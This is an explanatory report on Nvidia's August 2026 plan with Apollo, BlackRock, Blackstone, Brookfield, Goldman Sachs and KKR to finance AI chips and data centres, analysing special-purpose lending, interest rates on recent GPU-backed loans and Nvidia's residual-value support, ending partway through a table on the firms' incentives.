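# AI infrastructure as an asset class for private credit after Nvidia's $500 billion Wall Street partnerships

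## What Nvidia and six finance firms announced in August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), announced preliminary agreements with six large finance firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The aim, according to a joint press release (Nvidia, 2026), is to raise more than $500 billion from other investors "over time" for AI chips and data centres. The firms would do this through financing platforms, standing arrangements that each raise money for many projects. Nvidia named three kinds of borrower: AI labs, which develop the models; enterprises, which are companies in other industries that want AI capacity; and AI clouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which mainly rent out AI chips.

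These borrowers want compute, meaning AI computing capacity: the chips, the networking that joins them and the data centres that house them. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia first made for computer graphics and which later proved well suited to training and running AI models. GPUs are by far the largest expense in building an AI data centre, according to *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, a Bloomberg report by Brush, King and Gillespie (2026). Nvidia proposes that investors treat this equipment like a pipeline or a toll road, as infrastructure that is expensive to build but is rented out on long contracts, so that lenders can lend against the rent.

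Five of the six firms mainly invest money for others, and Goldman Sachs is the only bank. Blackstone manages more than $1.3 trillion, and Apollo and Brookfield each manage more than $1 trillion. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, is taking part through its infrastructure arm, Global Infrastructure Partners, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Wall Street firms partner on US$500 billion AI financing venture* (2026). Apollo and KKR also own businesses that sell retirement products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in August that he had approached only these six firms and that none had turned him down.

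Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% on the afternoon the news came out, though a one-day move is hard to attribute to one cause. The plan was the main topic among private lenders that week, according to Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026).

### What the $500 billion is

The $500 billion is the amount Nvidia hopes the platforms will eventually raise between them. Nothing the parties have published commits anyone to that sum, so the term "funding commitment" in Bloomberg's headline is too strong. Nvidia said in a company blog post that the figure is not Nvidia revenue, a single fund, or a commitment to a single customer.

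The money would come from outside investors and go to projects that buy or lease compute. Much of it would presumably reach Nvidia, since its chips are the main expense, but only as customers borrow and place orders. Each finance firm would raise its own capital and decide for itself which projects to back, after assessing the customer, the likely use of the equipment and what the equipment would be worth later. The platforms are separate from Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI, which could have led readers to think the money was for a single customer. Bloomberg had reported in July that Nvidia was in talks to backstop as much as $250 billion of OpenAI's leases, which means promising to pay if OpenAI did not.

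The $500 billion is to come "over time", but nobody has said how much time. Spread over two years, it would be $250 billion a year, about a third of the $730 billion or more that Reuters expected the big technology companies to spend on AI in 2026. Spread over ten years, it would be $50 billion a year, or about 7%. The two-year pace would change how the industry pays for its equipment, while the ten-year pace would be a useful addition to what lenders already do.

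It is also unclear how much of the money would be new. Executives indicated to Brush and colleagues that many deals already in progress would count towards the total. Some partners were already working with Nvidia on similar projects before August. About two years earlier, BlackRock helped to form the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group supported by Nvidia that funds data centres, and Nvidia is a founding investor in KKR's data centre company, Helix Digital Infrastructure. If the firms count loans they would have made anyway, they could reach $500 billion while adding much less than that to the supply of finance. Neither Nvidia nor its partners have published a baseline that outsiders could use to check how much of the money is new.

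### Legal status

The announcement is based on memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do. Such memorandums usually leave the main commercial terms open until the parties sign a full contract, and either side can generally withdraw before then. Nvidia's press release ended with the statement that the partnerships "remain subject to execution of the final agreements".

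The press release promised capital "at attractive rates for NVIDIA customers", but Nvidia and the six firms did not disclose those rates, a timetable or how much of the total each firm would provide. Nvidia said it may cover some of the shortfall, for up to 25% of a project, if equipment turns out to be worth less than expected.

Sixteen days later the company was more guarded. In the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 August, Nvidia (2026) told shareholders that these and other preliminary arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements". Companies routinely put cautious language in such filings, so this is no sign that the talks were in trouble, but it is still the most exact public description of the arrangements' status at the time.

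As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced that any of the six firms had signed a final agreement, though a firm could have signed without announcing it. A person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg in August that the first deals would start coming to market "within months". One of the firms could finance a single project and count it towards the total before the wider agreement is complete.

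Nvidia reported in November that its revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier. The platforms announced in August are unlikely to have contributed much to that revenue, and the case for them depends on future sales.

### The borrowing in outline

Most of the financing the firms plan is debt. According to the person who spoke to Brush and colleagues, the compute will serve as collateral, the property that a lender can take and sell if the borrower fails to pay. The legal borrower will often be a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that its sponsors set up to own specific assets and borrow against them, separate from their other business. An SPV might borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time, own the compute and lease it to one of Nvidia's customers. That customer is the tenant, and its lease payments service the debt. If the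 tenant stops paying, the lenders can normally claim the SPV's equipment and contracts but not pursue the sponsors for any remaining debt.

Only part of the plan is private credit, though commentators use that label for all of it. Private credit consists of loans that investment funds and insurers make and hold themselves, outside banks and the public bond markets. Bloomberg's source expected a mixture of private offerings and bonds, and Goldman Sachs is positioning itself to lead the sale of the public bonds. The same funds and insurers may well buy both, but outsiders can follow a public bond's price from day to day, while the value of a private loan on a lender's books is largely the lender's own estimate.

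The debt, whether a bond or a loan, will be much easier to sell if it is investment grade, which means rated BBB-minus (or the equivalent) or higher. Rating agencies assign these grades based on how likely the debt is to be repaid. Regulation or their own rules prevent many insurers and pension funds from holding much debt rated lower. A young AI company seldom has an investment-grade rating itself. The hope is that debt backed by equipment, a long lease and perhaps someone else's guarantee can earn a higher rating than the tenant could alone.

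### What would make compute an asset class

Nvidia titled its blog post "NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class". "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data centre built for AI. An asset class is a group of investments similar enough for investors to price, rate and hold as one category, such as home mortgages or loans against commercial aircraft.

Aircraft are a helpful comparison because they are also expensive machines that wear out and that newer models displace. An airline leases a plane for years at an agreed rent, which gives the lender a predictable cash flow. Appraisers publish values for each model and age, so two lenders will value the same plane similarly. Decades of airline bankruptcies show how often such loans fail and how much lenders recover. When an airline fails, another will usually take the plane. A pension fund can therefore buy aircraft debt without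 learning much about any one aircraft.

Compute has some of this. Long leases can supply the cash flow, as long as the tenant can keep paying. Providers quote rents per GPU-hour, which gives lenders a common unit, but deals are still hard to compare because each large data centre has its own site, power supply and tenant. Nvidia's strongest claim is about resale. It argues that another operator can take over equipment that one no longer needs, because so many customers use the same chips and software.

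The weak point of AI chips as collateral is their short loss record. Large loans against them are only a few years old, and demand for the chips has grown throughout that time, so lenders have little experience of what they would recover in a slump. In its post, Nvidia described compute as an infrastructure asset because it earns revenue, serves a broad market, improves through software and can move to another user. It did not cite a loss history, since little exists yet. Rating agencies have to estimate losses from models and from experience with other kinds of equipment.

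The partners differ on how developed the market for compute-backed credit is. In the press release, Jim Zelter, Apollo's president, described compute as an asset class that "has emerged". David Solomon, who runs Goldman Sachs, spoke of the opportunity "to create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute", which suggests that there is not much of one yet. Solomon's description seems more accurate. Individual deals exist, but they don't yet have the standard terms and track record that would let investors treat them as one category.

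### Why the industry wanted outside money

For most of the AI boom, the biggest buyers of chips have been the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They earn enough from their existing businesses to fund much of their own construction, and they can borrow the rest cheaply. Their spending is now so large that even they have reason to seek outside capital, which smaller buyers have always needed.

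According to Nvidia's accounts, hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of its data centre products in the three months to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Everyone else (AI clouds, industrial companies, enterprises and governments) bought $40.3 billion, an increase of 138%, which raised their share of data centre sales from 41% to 45%. Fortune (2026) reported after the results that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects this share to reach roughly half. She also expects the AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, according to another report by Fortune (2026). The categories overlap, since labs rent from both hyperscalers and AI clouds, and hyperscalers themselves rent from AI clouds. Even so, Nvidia's growth increasingly depends on customers with weaker credit.

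Nvidia wrote in its August filing that AI clouds and model makers have significant demand but lack the ability to secure long-term infrastructure contracts and "investment-grade financing capacity", and that this could slow its own growth. It expected large cloud providers and enterprises with good credit ratings to keep securing their own land, power and buildings. The platforms therefore look like a solution for customers who could not easily borrow on these terms by themselves. However, executives gave Bloomberg the impression that the money would go to Nvidia's largest customers. Both could be true if the largest AI labs take most of the money, but the platforms would then serve a narrower group than Nvidia's talk of broad access implies.

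It is harder to measure how far the industry as a whole has moved from cash to debt, because company accounts do not match each dollar of AI spending to the profit or loan that paid for it. Bloomberg put Wall Street's financing of the data centre boom at hundreds of billions of dollars, but not all of this is lending. Much of it is direct investment in sites and purchases of the companies that run them. Nvidia's filing shows that the money customers owed the company rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July, which Nvidia attributed to longer payment terms on large orders from certain customers with investment-grade credit.

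Nvidia has borrowed too, selling $25 billion of bonds in June, its first issue since 2021. Its long-term debt rose from $7.5 billion to $32.4 billion in six months. Its customers are under financial strain, but Nvidia borrowed by choice. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash over the same six months, and it spent about $39 billion buying back its own shares.

That strain matters to Nvidia because it has to order parts and factory capacity long before customers pay. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, so it needs customers who can pay over the next several years. Nvidia could not lend them anything like $500 billion itself, since at the end of July it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, about a ninth of what it hopes the six firms will raise.

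## How chips are turned into long-term loans, and what makes the rate attractive

A loan against chips normally starts when a tenant agrees to rent compute for several years. A sponsor, such as an investment fund, then sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to buy the equipment and lease it to the tenant. The sponsor and its co-investors cover part of the purchase price with equity, and the SPV borrows the rest.

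Large clusters of chips arrive over months, so lenders often commit to a total and let the borrower draw the money as the equipment comes in, an arrangement called a delayed-draw term loan. CoreWeave, one of the largest borrowers in the business, pays 0.5% a year on the undrawn part of its August 2026 loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

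The contract with the tenant has to make the income dependable. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent, so increases in those costs do not reduce the money meant for lenders. A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it is used. The rent usually goes into an account that the lenders control. It first covers any running costs the SPV bears, then interest and principal, and the owners receive the rest. The owners also keep the equipment once the SPV has repaid its debt, unless the lease gives the tenant a right to buy it.

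If the tenant or the operator fails, lenders need more than a claim on the hardware, because a rack of GPUs earns nothing without power, cooling and staff. *KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists the rights lenders will want, including the rights to take over the main contracts, fix a borrower's breach themselves and bring in a new operator with access to the software. According to Rigsby's *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push*, borrowers on the new platforms would use designs that Nvidia specifies, so that operators are easier to replace.

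### How lenders limit their risk

Lenders watch two ratios in particular. Loan-to-value, the debt divided by the value of the assets behind it, matters most when lenders have to sell the equipment. If an SPV owes $65 million on chips worth $100 million, the ratio is 65%, and the chips could lose 35% of their value and still sell for enough to repay the loan. Debt-service cover, the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due, gives lenders a margin while the equipment is still earning. CoreWeave's August loan requires at least $1.35 of cash for every $1 due, with the test starting no later than the end of 2026.

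Chips lose value as they age, so a loan-to-value ratio that is comfortable in the first year can be too high by the third unless the borrower gradually repays principal alongside the interest, which is called amortisation. The last regular payment clears a fully amortising loan, while a partly amortising loan leaves a lump sum at the end, often called a balloon. The borrower has to fund the balloon by selling the equipment, leasing it again or taking out a new loan. The rating agency KBRA has observed that the risk of borrowers being unable to refinance has become more prominent in data centre lending, particularly for partly amortising loans.

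An SPV can also divide its debt into layers, or tranches. Senior lenders have the first claim on the cash and the collateral, while junior lenders accept a later claim in return for a higher rate. Suppose senior lenders provide $6 billion at 5% and junior lenders $2 billion at 9%. The SPV initially pays an average of 6% on the whole $8 billion. Splitting the debt does not change the total risk, but it lets insurers buy the senior debt and leave the junior debt to funds that want higher returns.

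The sponsor can sell the debt as a private placement, to a few investors who negotiate the terms directly and usually keep it, or as public bonds, which a wider group can trade. Private lenders can more easily accommodate an unusual lease or a staggered delivery schedule, but they generally expect some extra interest because the debt is hard to sell. Public bonds suit very large amounts. Morgan Stanley estimated in May 2026 that credit would finance about $1.75 trillion of data centre spending through 2028, including about $700 billion from private credit, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Nvidia taps US alts giants for $500bn AI financing*. On that estimate, most of the debt would come from banks and the bond markets.

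### A worked loan

An invented example shows how much the terms matter. An SPV buys $10 billion of systems with $2 billion of equity and $8 billion of debt, so its loan-to-value starts at 80%. It makes five equal annual payments, the first after one year. If D is the debt, r the interest rate, n the number of payments and B any lump sum left to the end, each payment P is:

P = r × (D − B ÷ (1 + r)^n) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

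If the SPV repays all the debt through equal annual payments, each payment is about $2.11 billion at 10% interest and $1.90 billion at 6%. If Nvidia promises to support $2.5 billion of the equipment's value at the end of the fifth year, the lenders could let the SPV defer repaying that much of the debt until then. The annual payment at 6% would then fall to $1.46 billion.

| | 10%, fully amortising | 6%, fully amortising | 6%, with $2.5bn left to the end |
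|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $2.11bn | $1.90bn | $1.46bn |
| Lump sum due with the fifth payment | None | None | $2.50bn |
| Total interest over five years | $2.55bn | $1.50bn | $1.78bn |
| Debt remaining after three payments | $3.66bn | $3.48bn | $4.89bn |
| Annual cash needed for cover of 1.35 | $2.85bn | $2.56bn | $1.97bn |

A very large rate cut of four percentage points lowers the SPV's annual payment by $0.21 billion. Postponing $2.5 billion of principal lowers it by a further $0.44 billion, about twice as much. The repayment schedule can therefore matter more than the interest rate to a tenant that cares mainly about its annual rent.

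Of the two reductions, only the lower rate saves the SPV money. The postponed principal must still be repaid, and postponing it adds about $0.28 billion in interest compared with repaying the whole loan on schedule at the same rate. After three payments, the SPV owes 49% of what the systems cost, compared with 35% for the fully amortising loan at 6%. Whether three-year-old chips would be worth 49% of their cost depends on how fast they depreciate.

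The saving from the lower rate is similar to a discount on the chips. An SPV paying 10% would have to borrow $0.80 billion less to bring its annual payment down to $1.90 billion, equivalent to an 8% cut in the price of the systems. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, told Brush and colleagues in August that the partnerships in effect make Nvidia's product cheaper without much of a cut in GPU prices. He added that future demand would become more sensitive to credit conditions.

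### What recent borrowers have paid

CoreWeave has been borrowing against GPUs for several years. In May 2024, funds managed by Blackstone led a facility of up to $7.5 billion, and funds managed by BlackRock took part, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024). Two of Nvidia's six partners had experience of this lending more than two years before August 2026.

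In CoreWeave's deals, a subsidiary borrows and pledges its assets to the lenders. The customers buy a cloud service, whereas under the platforms they would lease the compute from an SPV. CoreWeave's lenders therefore depend both on CoreWeave to keep the clusters running and on the customers to pay.

CoreWeave's cheapest loan of this kind in 2026 came in March, when it raised $8.5 billion. It could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the rest once the equipment was running steadily. The rating agencies Moody's and DBRS rated the loan A3 and A (low) respectively, both three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. CoreWeave said it was the first investment-grade loan backed by such equipment and a customer contract. Blackstone's credit and insurance arm was the anchor lender, and Goldman Sachs was among the arrangers. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion support the debt,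 according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That is more than twice the size of the loan, although the revenue presumably also has to cover power, staff and the data centre.

Two smaller loans followed. In May, CoreWeave (2026) borrowed $3.1 billion to serve two large customers that lacked investment-grade ratings. In August it borrowed another $2.6 billion against contracts with a mixed group of AI, financial and technology customers. Moody's rated both loans Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated them BB+, one step below.

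Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that buys GPUs and leases them to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is closer to what Nvidia and the six firms have in mind. Its manager, Valor Equity Partners, is an investment firm with long-standing ties to Musk. According to Apollo's deal summary, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a new SPV bought $5.4 billion of GPUs in February 2026 with $3.5 billion of debt led by Apollo and $1.9 billion of equity led by Valor. The triple-net lease and the debt both run for five years.

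Apollo appears to have made two such deals with almost the same numbers. In January, Apollo (2026) announced a $3.5 billion financing towards $5.4 billion of equipment for xAI, and named Nvidia as an anchor investor in Valor's fund. Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips* described the February loan as Apollo's second, after a similar one in November. The interest rate and guarantee discussed below are from the February deal.

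The biggest earlier deal is for Hyperion, a data centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). An SPV called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of debt for the project, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bond manager PIMCO was the anchor lender, and the financing also included $2.5 billion of equity, according to PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing*.

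Unlike the other deals, the Hyperion financing covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections. Meta did not mention chips in the roughly $27 billion budget it announced. The deal, which commentators often cite as a model for AI lending, has debt that runs for more than 23 years, a term that would make little sense for GPUs. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* explains that a well-located data centre with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, while newer chips can make a GPU cluster uncompetitive long before it stops working.

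| Deal | Debt | Who pays | Rating | Interest rate | Debt matures | Length of contract or lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, October 2025 | $27.3bn | Meta | A+ | 6.58% | 2049 | Four years, renewable |
| xAI vehicle, February 2026 | $3.5bn | xAI, with a SpaceX guarantee | Investment grade (private) | 7.375% | February 2031 | Five years |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5bn | Meta | A3 / A (low) | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | To the end of the loan |
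| CoreWeave, May 2026 | $3.1bn | Two customers below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 4.50% | After about 5.5 years | To the end of the loan |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6bn | AI, financial and technology customers | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 5.50% | September 2031 | About three years on average |

SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, is the usual benchmark for dollar loans, and the percentage added to it is the spread. The fixed and floating parts of CoreWeave's March loan suggest that lenders expected SOFR to average about 3.65%. If so, the May loan costs about 8.2% and the August loan about 9.2%. These figures are rough because expectations of SOFR will have changed between March and August.

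The August loan probably costs CoreWeave more than its spread implies. Lenders reportedly negotiated to provide 97 cents for each dollar CoreWeave has to repay, which adds roughly a percentage point a year and brings the total annual cost to around 10%. The 6% and 10% rates in the worked loan are therefore close to the lowest and highest CoreWeave paid for GPU-backed debt in 2026.

Differences of this size matter to AI clouds because they have so much debt. An increase of one or two percentage points in a company's overall interest costs "can completely break the business model", according to an assessment Fortune (2026) published in April. On $8 billion of debt, each percentage point costs $80 million in the first year.

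### Why some deals are cheaper

The customers' credit seems to affect the rate most. CoreWeave's March and May loans financed similar equipment, and in both cases the customer contracts lasted as long as the debt. Yet the spread rose from 2.25 points in March to 4.5 in May. The most obvious difference is that Meta was the paying customer for the March loan, while the customers for the May loan did not have investment-grade ratings. Other terms also differed, so the customers' credit may not account for the whole gap.

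CoreWeave's own credit seems to have counted for much less. The March loan is the cheapest of the three, even though it is non-recourse, so the lenders cannot pursue CoreWeave's other assets. CoreWeave guarantees the August loan, yet that loan is the most expensive. When CoreWeave borrowed dollars in June without collateral, it paid 9.625%, according to *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, an investment newsletter by capefearadvisors. It had borrowed at about 5.9% three months earlier, with Meta's contract and a pool of GPUs behind the debt.

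This gap also explains how a rate can be attractive to both sides. Nvidia has promised its customers attractive rates, while Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, told CNBC that the deals would offer investors attractive yields. A tenant that would pay more than 9% to borrow on its own benefits from any rate well below that. The lender benefits if it earns more than it would on an ordinary bond with the same rating.

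A guarantor can stand in for a strong tenant. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and guarantees the lease in that month's deal. Apollo says the guarantee supports the deal's investment-grade rating. Lenders had earlier been wary of xAI. When Valor first sought up to $12 billion, some wanted repayment within three years and a cap on the amount, according to *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*, Outlook Business' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The guarantee cannot fully explain why lenders became more willing, because Apollo made its first loan before SpaceX bought xAI. The January announcement gave no interest rate for that loan, so it is hard to tell how much interest the guarantee saved.

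Even with SpaceX's guarantee, the xAI vehicle pays about 1.5 percentage points more than CoreWeave paid on the fixed-rate part of its March loan. Both debts are investment grade, and the deals were only weeks apart. "Investment grade" covers ten ratings, and outsiders don't know which one the xAI debt has because its rating is private. A rating near the bottom of the range would explain much of the difference.

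Ideally, the lease lasts at least as long as the loan, but the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan run out, on average, about two years before the debt matures. CoreWeave can renew them or lease the capacity to someone else, subject to conditions. It presented the deal as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of GPUs, but lenders still charged for the risk. According to The Energy Mag, the arrangers first offered the loan at 99 cents on the dollar with a spread of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points, about the same spread as in May, and ended up raising the spread to 5.5 points. CoreWeave described the deal as "meaningfully oversubscribed", which could be true even if the loan was hard to sell at first, since a higher rate attracts more lenders.

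That extra point is probably the best available estimate of how much a shorter contract raises the rate, though it may partly reflect a change in the market over the summer. The higher rate could still be worth paying because, according to CoreWeave, customers often pay more for shorter contracts and many enterprises prefer them.

Hyperion has a much larger mismatch, with leases that start at four years and debt that matures in 2049. Lenders accepted it because Meta guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little, Meta must pay the joint venture, up to a cap. The guarantee will probably lapse some years before the debt matures, but the balance should be much smaller by then because the debt is fully amortising. Meta also covers any construction costs above 105% of the budget, according to findvalue23 in *Study*,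 another investment newsletter.

Lenders also accept a lower rate if they are repaid quickly, because they are then owed less by the time newer chips arrive. None of these deals lets us separate this effect from other influences on the rate, but some lenders initially demanded that xAI repay within three years, which suggests they were concerned about this risk. Faster repayment makes the annual payments larger, so it may do little to help a tenant that is short of cash.

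How easily lenders could re-let the collateral affects both the rate and the amount they will lend. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considers it important whether a customer will pay for the capacity when the first contract ends, which depends on the cost of moving work to it and on whether powered space is available. KBRA (2026) makes much the same point about re-leasing. Lenders to the xAI vehicle advanced 65% of the cost of the chips. An earlier plan for a $20 billion vehicle, described by Longport, had a similar ratio, with $12.5 billion of debt. Hyperion's debt is about 92% of its total financing. Its lenders could accept a much thinner layer of equity because they have longer-lived collateral and promises from Meta.

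The rating determines who can buy the debt. CoreWeave's March loan was investment grade, and its lenders included insurers. The company sold the lower-rated loans in May and August through public syndication, in which banks offer pieces of a loan to many investors, who can then trade them.

A good credit rating does not guarantee the lowest interest rate. S&P rates the Hyperion debt one step below Meta's own, but the newsletter findvalue23 pointed out that it pays 6.58%, compared with about 5.44% on Meta's ordinary bonds due in 2053. The newsletter put the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. That estimate is too high because it assumes the full amount stays outstanding until 2049, whereas the SPV will repay it gradually. The price of the debt later rose by about 10%, which suggests Meta could have paid less.

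In return for the higher rate, Meta can leave after four years, subject to the guarantee, and does not record the SPV's debt as its own. Its auditor, EY, accepted that treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, meaning a judgement that was especially difficult to audit, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Borrowing through an SPV is expensive for a company with Meta's credit, but it could be cheaper than direct borrowing for the AI labs and AI clouds that Nvidia wants to help.

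### Nvidia's residual-value support

Residual value is what the equipment is worth at a given date, usually the end of the lease or loan. Nvidia has offered to cover part of a shortfall in that value, up to 25% of an opportunity. It calls this residual-value support and would provide it only "in some cases", after assessing each project separately. In its August filing, Nvidia describes the support as limited and "at our option". Lenders therefore can't count on it until Nvidia has signed a contract for their project.

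If every project received the maximum, the support would total $125 billion, or 25% of $500 billion. This is a ceiling, not a forecast. Nvidia has not said how many projects it expects to support, or whether the percentage applies to the cost of the equipment, the whole project or the debt. In the worked loan, 25% would be $2.5 billion if applied to the cost of the systems and $2 billion if applied to the debt.

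How much Nvidia would pay also depends on how it measures a shortfall. Suppose the parties to the worked loan expect the systems to be worth $4 billion after five years, and they turn out to be worth $3 billion. If Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of $2.5 billion, it pays nothing. If it has agreed to cover the first $2.5 billion of any shortfall from the expected $4 billion, it pays $1 billion. If the systems were worth only $1 billion, Nvidia would pay $1.5 billion under the minimum-value guarantee and $2.5 billion under the first-loss guarantee. Either guarantee would be enough to repay a $2.5 billion lump sum in these cases, but the first-loss guarantee would cost Nvidia more and leave more for the SPV's owners. Nvidia has not published which one it intends to use, and it may well vary by project.

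The main effect for lenders is that the lump sum no longer depends only on the price of used chips. Part of their risk is now that Nvidia will fail to pay, which most lenders would regard as a much smaller risk. They can then let the SPV repay less principal during the lease, so the rent can be lower. In the worked loan, going from 10% with no support to 6% with support cuts the annual payment by 31%, and about two thirds of that cut comes from postponing principal. The support may also help the debt get a better rating and so a lower rate, but no published deal shows by how much.

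The support is narrower than a rent guarantee because, on the terms published so far, it applies to the equipment's value. A tenant's default in the second year might not trigger it unless the contract provides for an early sale. By contrast, Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio cover part of the payments if the tenant defaults.

Nvidia says its 25% limit is "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements", but doesn't name any. Meta's guarantee for Hyperion is the closest of the earlier examples, but the incentives differ. Meta is the tenant there and would normally have to pay only if it decided to end a lease or not renew it. Nvidia would be supporting the value of equipment that other companies use, and its own newer chips are among the things most likely to reduce that value.

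### Deals under the new platforms

No deal under Nvidia's new platforms appears to have closed by early December 2026, so there is no published rate to compare with those above. CoreWeave completed its August loan around the time of Nvidia's announcement, but JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged it, and neither is one of Nvidia's partners.

Cobalt Intelligence's *Nvidia offers 25% residual support in AI finance push* describes several similar deals that some of the six firms have been working on elsewhere. The largest is with Broadcom, which competes with Nvidia by helping large customers design their own AI chips. Apollo and Blackstone announced an initial $35 billion transaction with Broadcom for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, under a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. So two of Nvidia's partners are also helping to finance a competitor's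 chips. KKR's data centre company, Helix, reported more than $10 billion of long-term capital commitments when it launched, but these are commitments to the company, not loans against particular chips.

Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion in an early-stage project in South Korea, and Brookfield has signed a non-binding term sheet for up to $9 billion. The Korean internet company NAVER has to finalise at least $9 billion of committed financing before Nvidia's investment can close.

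## The case for compute as infrastructure, and why the six firms joined

The lowest interest rates on loans against AI chips have so far depended mainly on a strong tenant or guarantor. Nvidia and its partners argue that lenders should give more weight to the equipment, as they do with a power plant, whose owner can usually sell the electricity to someone else if the first buyer fails.

### The power plant argument

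Jensen Huang outlined the case in a joint interview with executives from the six firms on the day of the announcement (CNBC, 2026). He argued that customers use AI compute to make products they can sell, so the equipment generates the income that repays the loan. Nearly every cloud provider uses Nvidia's systems, which run all the main kinds of AI model, so there are many possible customers. If one operator fails, another can take over the site. Nvidia also keeps improving CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips, so a cluster can do more work in its third year than when it was new.

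The supporters' best example is the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, told CNBC that customers still use A100s heavily and pay well for them. Nvidia says customers are still reserving them for several years at a time, which would extend their economic life towards a decade. A five-year loan would then end well before the chips stopped bringing in revenue. Nvidia also points to rising rents for the newer H100, although old chips are easiest to rent out during a shortage.

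The most persuasive argument is probably that of Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, who believes that investors' limits on how much they lend to any one company have held back AI lending. A bank lending against a house or an airliner considers the asset as well as the borrower. If investors treated compute the same way, an investor that had reached its limit for an AI lab might still lend against chips the lab rents, because another tenant could use them.

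These limits matter because the sums are so large. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50–60 billion, and Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, said that the US alone would need more than 70 gigawatts. At that price, 70 gigawatts would cost $3.5–4.2 trillion, and $500 billion would pay for eight to ten gigawatts. Lenders already have a lot of exposure to AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related financing makes up nearly a quarter of new investment-grade debt in the US (Roytburg, 2026, *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*).

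The argument also has support outside the six firms. Roytburg reports that Vivek Arya, who covers Nvidia for Bank of America, considers Nvidia's chips unusually easy to finance because they can move between operators and CUDA can extend their useful lives. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley was also positive, mainly because outside investors would supply most of the money. The National's *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (2026) reports that Cengiz Sen of the Swiss bank Julius Baer compared compute to a toll road because customers pay for every AI workload.

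Bank of America's analysts also told The National that the argument depends on residual value holding, and that Nvidia ensures this because it "guarantees asset quality". That overstates Nvidia's commitment, since it has offered to cover only part of a shortfall, on projects it chooses.

Arya was already enthusiastic about Nvidia in May, when his $350 price target was well above the consensus, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BofA's Vivek Arya Sees Nvidia at $350* (2026). More importantly, analysts who cover Nvidia are mainly asking whether the plan is good for its shareholders. Helping customers buy chips with borrowed money could benefit shareholders even if some of the lenders lose money. The analysts' support is therefore better evidence that the plan will help Nvidia's sales than that the loans are sound.

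### What the six firms earn and what they risk

A finance firm can earn money from a compute loan in several ways. It can charge the borrower a one-off fee for arranging the loan and selling it to investors. It can buy the loan with clients' money and charge them an annual fee, in which case the clients bear any loss. Or it can hold the loan and bear any loss itself, often through an insurer it owns, and keep the difference between what the loan earns and what the insurer pays policyholders.

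Apollo's finance chief said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that $62 billion of client money waiting to be invested would bring in about $400 million a year in management fees, or roughly 0.65%. Athene, Apollo's insurer, earned a net spread of 1.14% on its investments. At those rates, Apollo would earn about $6.5 million a year on $1 billion of compute debt if clients owned it and $11.4 million if Athene did. If the debt then lost a tenth of its value, the $100 million loss would fall on the clients in the first case and on Athene in the second, where it would equal almost nine years of spread. These rates are averages across Apollo's business, and compute debt may well earn more.

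| Firm | How it can earn from compute debt | Where its own money is at risk | Earlier AI investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Arranging fees, management fees, insurer's spread | Debt that Athene holds | Loans for xAI's chips, Broadcom financing |
| KKR | Arranging fees, management fees, insurer's spread | Debt that Global Atlantic holds, any stake of its own in Helix | Helix Digital Infrastructure |
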